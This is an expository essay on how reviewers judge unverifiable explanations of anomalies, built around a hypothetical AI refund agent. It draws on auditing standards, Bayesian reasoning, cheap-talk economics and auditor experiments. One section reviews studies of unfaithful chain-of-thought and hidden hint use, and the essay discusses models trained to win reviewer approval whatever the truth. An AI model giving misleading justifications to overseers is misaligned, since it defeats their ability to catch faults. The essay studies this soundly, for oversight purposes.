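# How reviewers judge persuasive machine-written explanations for anomalies they cannot check

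## What a reviewer faces when an explanation cannot be checked

People who oversee the work of others, or of machines, regularly see a result that looks wrong and ask for the reason. They can quickly settle the matter if they have records to check the answer against. Otherwise, they have to decide from the explanation alone. An invented case illustrates the problem.

An AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) handles refunds for an online shop. It reads complaints, approves or refuses refunds, sends the money and keeps the ledger. Based on earlier months, the shop's reviewer expected $100,000 of refunds this month, but the ledger shows $140,000. The reviewer asks why, and the agent fluently explains that a sales campaign brought in many first-time buyers and that first-time buyers return more goods, so refunds rose. All of this could be true, but the reviewer cannot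 see the underlying orders.

The case has five steps: an expectation, an anomaly, an inquiry, an explanation, and a decision to accept or to investigate. An anomaly is a result, record or action that departs from what the reviewer had reason to expect, here by $40,000. An explanation is a stated reason for the anomaly, whether or not it is the true cause. The campaign is an innocent explanation because, if it is right, nothing is wrong with the refunds. But the total could be the same if the agent had paid some claims twice, or if a group of customers had found wording that gets any claim approved. It may also be that the campaign took place but accounts for only $5,000 of the excess, and a fault caused the rest.

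### The same sequence in auditing

Auditors have long followed these steps, which they call "analytical procedures". In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies. Under its standard *AS 2305*, the auditor develops an expectation from relationships that ought to hold, using prior periods, budgets, industry figures or nonfinancial data, and compares it with the recorded amount. The auditor also considers beforehand how large a difference to accept without investigation. Larger differences may come from a change in the business, a change in accounting, an unusual transaction, chance, or a misstatement.

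The auditor may then ask the company's management for the reason, but should ordinarily corroborate the answer with evidence from another source. If no explanation is available, the auditor must use other procedures and consider that the unexplained difference may indicate a higher risk of misstatement. The PCAOB's archived text of this rule applied to audits of periods beginning on or after January 1, 1989.

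Bell and Wright (1997), in *When Judgment Counts*, divided the possible causes of an anomaly into errors, which require a correction to the accounts, and non-errors, such as a change in business conditions. They warned that a plausible but incorrect explanation from the client can lead the auditor to test the wrong thing, while a tight time budget leaves no time to look for another cause. They advised auditors to work out plausible causes themselves, from what they know of the client and its industry, before asking management.

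Two cautions from auditing apply to the refunds. The first concerns the source of the $100,000. If the reviewer took it from the agent's own forecast, the comparison only checks the agent's figures against each other and proves little. Auditors call this "circular auditing", and in June 2024 the PCAOB proposed to forbid auditors from basing their expectations on the company's own amount. New leaders then dropped nearly all of the PCAOB's pending rule-writing projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), and the November 2026 agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* has no project on analytical procedures. The IAASB, which writes auditing standards used outside the United States, is revising the international standard, with comments due by December 15, 2026, according to its *Strengthening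 the Risk-Based Audit Framework*.

The other caution is that the party under review may control the records. Managers who can override a company's controls can also adjust the figures until the expected relationships appear, which is why the PCAOB considers analytical procedures alone poorly suited to detecting fraud. The refund agent both pays the money and writes the ledger, so a monthly total of exactly $100,000 would not prove that nothing was wrong.

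### Two errors, and why more acceptance is not better judgment

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong explanation (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The PCAOB's *AS 2315* uses close equivalents for conclusions auditors draw from samples, "incorrect acceptance" and "incorrect rejection", and treats the first as more serious. An auditor who wrongly rejects a balance wastes effort on more work, but the further evidence will ordinarily correct the mistake, whereas an incorrect acceptance leaves the misstatement in the accounts.

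That reasoning assumes that further evidence exists and that the auditor can get it. When the reviewer cannot check, a false rejection may never be discovered either. The shop might suspend the agent and leave customers waiting for money it owes them, and nobody would learn that the campaign was the cause after all. So a procedure that reduces false acceptances by rejecting nearly everything does not solve the problem.

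Suppose that three reviewers each judge the same 200 explanations, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted | False rejections | Wrong ones rejected | False acceptances | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Discerning | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 140 |

The lenient reviewer accepts 20 more right explanations than the cautious one, but also 20 more wrong ones. Both accept right explanations 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This gap is the simplest measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right explanations from wrong ones. The discerning reviewer discriminates better, with a gap of 40 points.

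The share of correct decisions can hide this. Suppose 180 of the 200 explanations are right, and the cautious and lenient reviewers keep the same habits. The cautious reviewer makes 120 correct decisions and the lenient one makes 152. The lenient reviewer appears far better, but still accepts 12 of the 20 wrong explanations, while the cautious one accepts 8. We therefore cannot tell whether an explanation helped people judge if an experiment reports only accuracy, or only how often people agreed with the machine. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) addressed this problem in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by giving every participant four right answers and four wrong ones, since people who trust a nearly perfect machine will mostly be right whether or not they evaluate its answers.

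### No access, no expertise, no time

A reviewer may be unable to check an explanation because the evidence is unavailable. The order records may be in a database the reviewer is not allowed to open, or nobody may have kept them. The PCAOB lists a lack of readily available detailed evidence as one situation in which analytical procedures are useful. A reviewer may also have the evidence but lack the expertise to read it. For example, understanding the order files may require knowing how the payment system records a partial return. A reviewer with both the evidence and the expertise may still lack the time, since one person cannot go through 3,000 refunds in an afternoon.

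A reviewer who lacks expertise can hire an expert, and one who lacks time can check a sample. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion would do. Fifty refunds drawn at random might expose a pattern of double payments. But a reviewer without access has nothing to sample, and must decide how much weight to give an unverified explanation using only the explanation itself and what he or she already knows about the shop.

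Research reproduces some of these obstacles more than others. Experiments on auditors who receive a client's explanation mostly reproduce missing access. The participants are trained to check the explanation, but they read a written case and have no ledgers to check it against. The same is true of most experiments that vary who or what gives the explanation. Studies of professional skepticism and of the review of written work also add time pressure.

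Laboratory experiments with machine-written explanations usually test people who lack the expertise to check them. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, so that they could follow the explanations but seldom solve the problems. Experiments with doctors and other experts limit access instead, by giving reviewers a written case rather than the patient or the original material. When a second machine argues or criticizes, experimenters often either limit the human judge's access by withholding a text that the machines can read, or choose questions beyond the judge's knowledge. Experiments that change the reviewer's procedure use all of these designs. Inspection reports and accounts of deployed agents describe real obstacles rather than experimental ones, and the most common is probably lack of time.

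### What kind of text a machine's explanation is

A language model produces text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text before it. When the reviewer asks about the $140,000, the model generates a reply from the question and the other text it has been given. This process does not guarantee that the reply describes the computation that led the agent to approve the refunds weeks earlier.

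People take three kinds of text for a machine's explanation. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, often written by another model. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the raw traces. An after-the-fact justification is an argument for an answer the model has already reached. The refund agent may have written a trace for each of several thousand claims, but its paragraph about the campaign is a justification.

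Readers can find a justification more helpful than a text that is closer to the model's own work. In the study by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered the questions and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. Participants still rated 83.0% of the justifications as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

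Researchers call a text faithful if it reflects the computation that the model actually performed. A faithful text can still be false, since the agent's paragraph could accurately report a mistaken inference about the campaign. The paragraph could also be invented and happen to be correct. The shop first needs to know why refunds rose, which the orders would show. If the agent's own approvals caused the rise, the main question becomes how the agent decided.

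Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful. The model may already have reached its answer and then written reasoning to fit it. It may need the extra computation that writing a trace allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or the wording may carry content that an ordinary reader cannot see. Each failure needs a different test.

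The most common test checks whether a model chose its answer first and then built reasoning to support it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. Across models, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Among hint types, it was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model itself had given this answer before.

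The exact percentages deserve little weight. The overall rate on the same cases was 82.6% with a second automatic grader. For DeepSeek R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. Still, even the best model's traces left out the hint in about one case in ten.

The answer users see is less complete than the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The search was crude, because its words included "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace may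 contain by accident. These models also hadn't been asked for their reasons, whereas the shop's reviewer does ask.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can omit one cause and describe the others correctly. That is a fair point about faithfulness, but a paragraph that reports the campaign and omits the double payments still misleads the shop, even if everything it says is correct.

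Other studies test whether a model's explanations affect or help predict what it does. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into traces to see whether what follows changes, and concludes that a trace's causal role depends on how difficult the task is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models predict another model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results suggest that explanations carry information about how a model tends to decide, but they don't show that a particular explanation of one month's refunds is right.

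*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more doubtful about models' explanations of themselves. It considers genuine introspection unlikely and notes that the same model, given the same input, can produce different explanations on different runs. A reviewer who asked the refund agent twice might be given the campaign as the explanation the first time and a faulty batch of goods the second.

Newer models have not removed the difficulty. Davies and Bearman compared what the leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that the model could complete many more tasks with no trace at all. Anthropic's evaluations kept finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind's safety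 reports did not cover faithfulness systematically. Few outsiders can measure faithfulness themselves, because developers have reasons to withhold raw traces. Competitors could train models on the traces, which also sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

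## Theory: how much an unverified explanation should count

An explanation that a reviewer cannot check is still evidence, and probability theory has a rule for how much it should count. The rule depends on how often the reviewer would hear an explanation this good if there were a fault, and how often if there were none:

> odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × (chance of hearing the explanation if there is a fault ÷ chance of hearing it if there is none)

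This is Bayes' theorem written in odds. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. The economist Milgrom (1981) used the same form in *Good News and Bad News* to define neutral news, a signal that is equally likely in every state of the world and so leaves every belief unchanged. If the refund agent can produce an equally good story whether or not there is a fault, the ratio is one and the reviewer learns nothing from the story.

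Suppose a fault causes one in ten overshoots like the shop's. The agent offers an explanation as good as the sales campaign 95% of the time when there is no fault and 80% of the time when there is one. Over 1,000 months with such overshoots, the reviewer would hear a good explanation in 855 of the 900 months without a fault and in 80 of the 100 months with one. A fault is therefore present in 80 of the 935 months with a good explanation, so hearing a good explanation lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 8.6%.

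Now suppose that the marketing team keeps its own count of first-time buyers, and the reviewer checks whether that count is large enough to produce $40,000 of extra refunds. The explanation passes this check in 90% of sound months and 20% of faulty ones. A pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2.4%.

| What the reviewer learns | Chance of this if there is a fault | Chance of this if there is none | Chance of a fault afterwards |
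|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a good explanation | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| The agent gives no good explanation | 20% | 5% | 30.8% |
| The check passes | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| The check fails | 80% | 10% | 47.1% |

The weight of the campaign story depends as much on how often the agent could have come up with something similar to cover a fault as on how well the story fits the innocent case. That good fit may make the story feel stronger than it is. If the agent could produce a similar story in only 8% of faulty months, the same paragraph would bring the chance of a fault below 1%. The table also shows that a poor answer can be stronger evidence than a good one, because an agent that nearly always has a good explanation rarely gives a poor one by accident.

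A reviewer can multiply the ratios for the explanation and the check only if these two pieces of evidence are independent given whether there is a fault. The marketing team's count roughly meets that condition, but a count from the agent's own ledger would not.

### When the evidence is good enough to close the case

Whether 8.6% is low enough depends on costs. Say an investigation costs the shop $500 and a missed fault costs $10,000, which is 20 times as much. Closing the case costs, on average, $10,000 times the chance of a fault, so the shop should investigate whenever that chance is above 5%. After the explanation alone, the expected loss from closing is about $856, and the shop should investigate. After a passed check it is about $241, and the shop can close the case. (This assumes that an investigation always finds the fault in time. If it finds only half of them, the threshold rises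 to 10%.)

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same logic to a physician deciding on a biopsy, where the payoffs determine how probable the disease must be before the biopsy is worthwhile. They value information by how much it improves the best decision available. By that measure, asking the refund agent is worth nothing here, because the shop should investigate either way, after a good explanation (8.6%) or a poor one (30.8%). The marketing team's count is worth about $215, because it lets the shop skip most investigations at a small risk.

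Whether a case can be closed also depends on the starting chance of a fault. With these numbers, a good explanation would justify closing a case that otherwise needed investigation only if that chance started between 5% and about 5.9%. A passed check would justify closing it if the chance started anywhere between 5% and about 19%.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and answer. The model computed the explanation from these, and processing information cannot create more of it. Real people may still benefit if the explanation helps them notice something in the inputs, although Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

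The shop's reviewer, by contrast, cannot see the orders. The agent's paragraph could contain facts that the reviewer has no other way of learning. It could also contain invented ones, and the proof does not provide a way to tell them apart.

### Costless talk

The 95% and 80% above are invented. Economists study what would determine such rates when the explainer has something to gain. In their models, a sender who knows the truth chooses a message, and a receiver reads it and acts. Talk is "cheap" when a false message brings the sender no more effort or penalty than a true one and the receiver cannot verify either.

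Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that under standard assumptions such a sender reveals only a range containing the truth, and that more information gets through when the two parties' goals are closer. Wolitzky's MIT course slides on cheap talk, *Lecture 4* (2024), work through a simple version that fits the refunds well. Suppose the campaign could account for anything from nothing to $40,000 of the excess, with every amount equally likely. The reviewer wants the right figure, while the agent does best if the reviewer believes a figure $4,000 too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred figure.

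The reviewer cannot trust exact figures, because the agent would gain by inflating them. At most, the agent can credibly report whether the campaign accounts for less or more than $12,000. A reviewer who hears "less" will estimate $6,000, and one who hears "more" will estimate $26,000. If the true figure is exactly $12,000, the agent would like the reviewer to believe $16,000, which is $10,000 from either estimate, so it does equally well with either report. It does better with "less" if the true figure is lower and with "more" if it is higher. Once the agent's preferred exaggeration reaches $10,000, even this coarse report carries no information.

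A reviewer who can only accept or investigate is worse off still. Wolitzky notes that if there are only two actions and the sender always wants the same one, no equilibrium is informative. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. If some wording won acceptance more often than others, the sender would use it every time, whether or not there was a fault. The reviewer would then learn nothing from it, so the likelihood ratio in the odds rule would be one.

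The argument can apply to a language model even if it doesn't scheme. If its developer trained it on reviewers' approval, the training would favor whatever wording reviewers had approved, including in months when something was wrong. An agent trained on whether its explanations proved correct would be closer to the shop's interests, so the theory allows its explanations to be informative. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the confidence that an AI states in its own answers.

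A comparison can convey some information even when the buyer can't check it. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who profits equally from selling either one to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and in Wolitzky's example, telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the shop might learn more by asking the agent which of two batches of refunds is more doubtful than by asking whether anything is wrong. But this works only if the agent doesn't care which batch the shop inspects, and Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria hold if the speaker has even a slight preference.

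### When writing stops being costly

Written text has often carried information because it took effort to produce. In Michael Spence's theory of signaling, a signal is credible if it is enough easier for good candidates to send than for bad ones that only the good ones find it worth sending. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what happens when writing no longer takes that effort, using applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once the models were in wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers they hired.

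Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signals at all. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). They found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived, and that employers turned to workers' past jobs instead.

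Although the 19% and 14% concern job applicants and come from a model of the market rather than from observed hiring, the same mechanism applies to explanations of anomalies. A bookkeeper who had to invent a detailed, consistent story for a missing $40,000 would need time and skill, and might make a mistake. A language model can write the false story as easily as the true one, so a reviewer who learned to judge explanations from people may assign too high a likelihood ratio to a machine's text.

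### Disclosure that someone can verify

Milgrom's model of a sales encounter differs in one assumption and has the opposite result. The salesman can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false claims. The buyer can also tell when the salesman is withholding something and assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

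A salesman with the best possible data will show it. A buyer who sees no data can then rule out the best case, so a salesman with the second-best data also does better by showing it. The same reasoning applies at each level down, until a buyer who sees no data concludes that it must be the worst possible. The buyer doesn't need to detect lies, but does need to know that the data exists and treat its absence as bad news.

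People do not reliably account for information that others withhold. In a simple disclosure game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders had left out, unless they received repeated feedback. Most reviewers get little feedback, because they seldom learn whether an explanation they accepted was true.

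Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst item shown. A reviewer who samples 50 refunds should therefore not let the agent pick them, because all 50 could be genuine and the reviewer would still learn little about the rest.

The agent's paragraph about the campaign is costless talk. A payment company's record of the same refunds is close to verifiable disclosure, because the agent cannot alter it. Many cases fall in between, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two models as the ends of a continuum. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a middle course in which AI agents give each other their reasoning in a structured form and the recipient verifies a limited amount of it.

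An explanation can thus be useful even when it should hardly change the reviewer's mind, because it may contain claims that someone can test. A reviewer can check "A sales campaign brought in first-time buyers" against the marketing team's count, but should give less credit to "Customer behavior shifted" because it offers nothing specific to check.

### Why people give explanations more weight than the rule allows

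Psychologists have found several habits that would lead a reviewer away from the odds rule. One is to believe a text more readily when it is fluent, meaning easy to take in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge the easy ones true. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so fluency should make reviewers more lenient towards both correct and incorrect explanations without helping them tell the two apart.

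Explaining a possibility can also make people more confident that it is true. Koehler found this effect, for both explaining and imagining, in the experiments he reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people must temporarily treat a possibility as true to explain it, and that while they do, this assumption affects how they see the problem, judge evidence and look for more, at the expense of the alternatives.

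*Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an experiment by Anderson that shows how explaining a relationship can make belief in it persist. Participants looked at data on whether risk-taking people make better firefighters, explained the relationship, and then learned that the data were fictitious. They still believed in the relationship more strongly than people who had explained nothing. Writing an explanation for the opposite relationship weakened the belief but did not remove it. Koonce later tested explanation and counterexplanation on auditors.

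In most of these experiments, people wrote the explanation themselves, but a reviewer usually receives one. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested the reviewer's situation more directly. They gave 130 people five claims, for example that quarantines ended the Black Death, with or without a short explanation of how. The explanation raised average confidence from 58.9 to 70.0 on a 100-point scale.

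In a second experiment with 52 people, a named speaker made the claims. Giving an explanation raised the speaker's perceived reliability from 45.0 to 58.4, and this rise statistically accounted for about 90% of the increase in confidence. That share is uncertain because the same few people gave both ratings, and one rating may have influenced the other. Still, it suggests that readers take an explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. That is often reasonable with people, since someone who knows nothing about medieval plague will struggle to describe how quarantines worked. But a language model can describe the mechanism whether or not the claim is true. Tešić and Hahn also found that an explanation helped an unreliable speaker more than a reliable one, so the refund agent's explanation may have the most influence on reviewers who start out distrusting it.

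People also seem to prefer the explanation whose cause was more likely to have been present, given the event. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a technical report from the 1970s, Fischhoff gave 282 people events with two possible causes. For example, a person stole office supplies, and was either poor or unreliable. Some participants chose the better explanation. Others answered related questions, such as which cause made the theft more likely, or which was more likely to have been present given the theft. The choices of better explanation most closely matched the answers to the latter question. Fischhoff had kept only examples on which answers to the questions differed. In the full set the answers mostly agreed, so such differences may be uncommon in everyday cases.

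This would matter for the refunds. The campaign almost certainly took place, which makes it an attractive explanation by the standard Fischhoff's participants used, but it may not have been large enough to add $40,000. If it brought in 400 new buyers who spent $50 each and returned a quarter of what they bought, it added $5,000, leaving $35,000 unexplained. A reviewer who asks only whether there was a campaign would still accept the explanation.

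Reviewers may not notice that they have skipped this step. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how each one works. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They studied people's confidence in their own knowledge, not their acceptance of other people's explanations, but the finding suggests that a reviewer can feel that the campaign explains the refunds until they have to write down the number of buyers, the average order and the return rate.

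### Careful reading and its limits

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, may help identify which reviewers are most at risk. In this model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told students about a proposed new exam. Persuasion depended most on the quality of the arguments when students thought the exam might apply to them, and on the source's expertise when they thought it would not start for ten years.

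The model predicts that reviewers who are hurried, tired or lacking the relevant knowledge will accept a machine's explanation because it is long, sounds confident or comes from a system with a good reputation. With more time and more responsibility for the outcome, they should rely more on the explanation's arguments. Other experiments test the effect of reputation by varying who or what gives the explanation.

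For a reviewer with no access to the evidence, careful reading may not be enough. It can expose a contradiction, or a claim that conflicts with something the reviewer knows, but not a false explanation that is consistent and plausible. The better an AI model writes, the more of its false explanations will pass such a reading. The model of persuasion predicts when people will attend to arguments, whereas the odds rule depends on whether the arguments differ between sound months and faulty ones.

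### The rates that theory leaves open

The decision in the calculations above depends heavily on the starting chance of a fault and on how often the agent produces a good explanation when there is a fault and when there isn't. If the agent could produce a good explanation in only 40% of faulty months instead of 80%, the chance of a fault after hearing one would be about 4.5%, and the shop could close the case without any check. It could also do so if faults caused only one overshoot in 20.

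The shop could estimate the agent's rates by planting known faults in copies of its ledger, asking the agent to explain the totals, and counting how often reviewers find the explanations convincing. It would need to repeat the test with sound ledgers for comparison.

The psychological findings have a similar gap. They predict that fluent, detailed explanations will raise belief, but not by how much for a trained reviewer with money at stake, or whether false explanations will raise it as much as true ones. Tešić and Hahn compared claims with and without an explanation but did not compare right explanations with wrong ones, so the 11-point rise they found could reflect good judgment, bad judgment or some of each.

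## Experiments on auditors who hear a client's explanation

Since the 1980s, auditing researchers have tested how auditors judge doubtful explanations. They give practicing auditors a case about an invented company, which contains an odd-looking figure and, usually, management's explanation for it. The auditors then rate how likely the explanation is to be true, say what they think caused the figure, or decide how many further tests to plan. Often the researchers have planted a misstatement in the accounts, so they know that an innocent explanation is wrong and can count how many auditors accept it.

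A typical odd figure is the gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. Suppose a company's margin rises from 30% to 35%, and its manager says that customers have switched to more profitable products. The auditor cannot tell from the margin alone whether this is the cause, because overcounting the stock in the warehouse at the end of the year would also raise it. Accountants calculate the cost of goods sold by subtracting the value of this closing stock from the value of everything the company had available to sell, so an overcount makes that cost too low.

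Most of these experiments have no matching case in which the same explanation is true. They can therefore measure how often auditors accept false explanations, but they provide little evidence about how often auditors reject true ones. As a result, a method that simply makes auditors more suspicious will look like an improvement.

### Where the search for a cause breaks down

In a 1991 study in *The Accounting Review*, Bedard and Biggs asked 21 auditors to think aloud while they worked on a set of accounts, which let the researchers trace the steps that led to right and wrong answers. A single planted error had caused a fairly complex pattern of differences between the projected figures and the company's own. According to Ballou's *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review* (1996), the auditors seemed good at noticing the pattern but had difficulty thinking of a cause that would fit it.

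Bell and Wright trace some of the trouble to an earlier stage, warning that auditors who examine discrepancies one account at a time can miss the combination that points to the cause. In the refund example, if first-time buyers really are sending back more goods, the warehouse should be receiving more parcels, whereas if the agent is paying some claims twice, refunds will rise without any increase in parcels. A reviewer who looks only at the refund total cannot tell these two causes apart.

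Auditors can stop searching too soon when the client offers an explanation. In another 1991 study by Bedard and Biggs, which Ballou also describes, 12 of 42 auditors (29%) adopted the client's incomplete explanation. With only 42 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 44%. More expert auditors had less of this difficulty but still had some.

Ballou thinks the auditors most likely failed to consider enough alternatives. A 1990 experiment by Heiman supports this. Many of her auditors thought of at most two other possible causes, and those auditors then rated the client's suggested cause as more likely than before. Ballou compares this with a psychological study by Mehle, whose participants listed only some of the possible causes of a problem but believed their lists were complete. Auditors may likewise assume that there are no causes beyond the ones they have thought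 of.

Evidence that contradicts an explanation helps only if the reviewer recognizes it and uses it. In *Auditors' Use of Inconsistent Evidence*, Bedard and Maroney (1997) had auditors at three levels of seniority explain a set of financial figures, then gave them more information and let them revise their explanations. Managers and seniors were better than assistants at noticing evidence that did not fit. Managers were the best at working that evidence into a new explanation, and they also produced more and better explanations after seeing it. A junior reviewer at the shop might read that the warehouse had received no extra parcels and not see that this counts against the campaign, while a more senior one might see the conflict but still keep the campaign as the explanation.

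These auditors were revising their own explanations. *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) describes a further problem with listening to someone else's, based on research by co-author Billy Brewster. He found that when auditors do not understand a client's business well, listening carefully can fix the client's lies in their memory. When later asked for the facts, they recalled the lies instead of accurate information they had worked out earlier. In other experiments, he found that auditors without an accurate picture of how the client's business worked were less likely to spot a wrong explanation.

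This is a practical reason for Bell and Wright's advice to work out possible causes before asking management. It is also a reason to write those causes down, since a note made before the conversation will not change afterwards.

### Writing the case for an explanation, and the case against it

Auditors have to document their reasons, so they often write out a client's explanation for the file. In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) ran two experiments to test whether writing out an explanation changes what auditors believe. The experiments involved an unusual change in a company's gross margin and a suggested innocent cause. She published the work as an article in 1992.

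In *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997), auditors with an average of 2.8 years' experience read about a company and its industry, and then about detailed discussions in which the client attributed fluctuations to a change in the mix of products sold. One group wrote an explanation of how this change could have caused the fluctuations, while a control group wrote nothing. All the auditors then rated how likely it was that the change was the cause.

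Koonce found that auditors who had written an explanation rated it as more likely. Auditors who wrote a counterexplanation, a reason why the proposed explanation might be false, came to believe the explanation less. An auditor who carefully writes up the client's reason may therefore grow more confident in it without learning anything new about the company.

Chung objects to the first result because the auditors explained the cause that the case materials already favored, so they may simply have worked out which answer was right. She would have found the result more convincing if they had explained a wrong cause and come to believe it. The control group had read the same materials, which weakens the objection. But the auditors could have taken a request to explain a cause as a hint that it was correct, and a request for reasons against it as a hint that it was wrong.

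Other experiments that Chung reviews had conflicting results on how far experience protects auditors. Anderson and Wright (1988) found that explaining how a misstatement could have occurred affected students' judgments but not those of auditors with about three years' experience. Church (1991), however, found an effect among auditors with two and a half years' experience. His participants had to say whether an error lay in the sales or the purchasing side of a business. Some justified their choice in writing and gave their name and address in case they had to discuss it later. These auditors then preferred information that supported their choice, while the control group did not. Church's procedure combined explaining with a public commitment, so it is hard to say which of the two caused this preference.

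#### Which to write first

Koonce also had auditors write both an explanation and a counterexplanation, varying the order. She predicted that the first one would have more influence, but the second seemed to have more, so that auditors who explained first and then argued against the explanation ended up more doubtful of it than those who did the reverse. Koonce called the data only suggestive and said the result needed replication.

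Auditors who had to begin with the counterexplanation found the task significantly harder. They may have written weaker arguments, in which case the order mattered only because it affected the quality of what they wrote. Koonce suggested that people may naturally need to understand an explanation before they can attack it. Chung notes that Hoch found the opposite effect in 1984 with students who predicted future events. The reasons the students wrote first had more influence because they made it harder to think of reasons for the other side.

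Writing first how the campaign could have raised refunds, and then why it might not have, is easier for the shop's reviewer than the reverse. This order may also be more effective, and little would be lost if the order turned out to have no effect.

#### When arguing against a judgment makes it worse

Koonce measured how much auditors believed an explanation, and lower belief is an improvement only if the explanation is wrong. Chung's own experiment came closer to measuring accuracy. She gave 271 accountants, with an average age of 24, the records of a fast-food chain whose managers had overstated the inventory. Some worked alone and others in groups of three. They rated the inventory from 1, "fairly stated", to 9, "not fairly stated", so higher ratings were more accurate. Half then wrote reasons their rating might be right, and the other half wrote reasons it might be wrong. They all then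 rated the inventory again.

Chung divided them at the average first rating, 4.85, into those who had been relatively accurate and those who had not. Their average final ratings were:

| First judgment | After writing reasons for it | After writing reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate (inventory seemed fair) | 2.97 | 3.84 |
| Accurate (inventory seemed misstated) | 7.21 | 6.41 |

Arguing against an inaccurate judgment helped about as much as arguing against an accurate one hurt. The evidence for the harm is stronger, because the difference for accurate judgments (bottom row) was statistically clear, while the difference for inaccurate ones (top row) was marginal. About half of the top-row difference also existed before anyone wrote anything. The accountants who would later argue against their inaccurate judgments started at 3.19, compared with 2.77 for those who would defend theirs.

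This looks like a general loss of certainty. People moved towards the middle of the scale from whichever side they had started on, as one would expect if writing counterarguments made them doubt themselves without showing them the right answer. If the same thing happens with clients' explanations, a reviewer who writes a counterexplanation for every one will reject more of both the false and the true ones. Chung could not test this directly, because every participant saw the same misstated inventory and argued against their own judgment rather than a client's.

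Accountants who worked alone were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The 19 out of 77 who correctly said that the inventory was misstated were 64% confident on average, and those who were wrong were 66% confident. Groups did considerably better, with 37 out of 65 giving the right answer, and those groups were somewhat more confident than the groups that were wrong. Chung's groups had slightly more audit experience than the individuals, but groups still did better after she adjusted for it.

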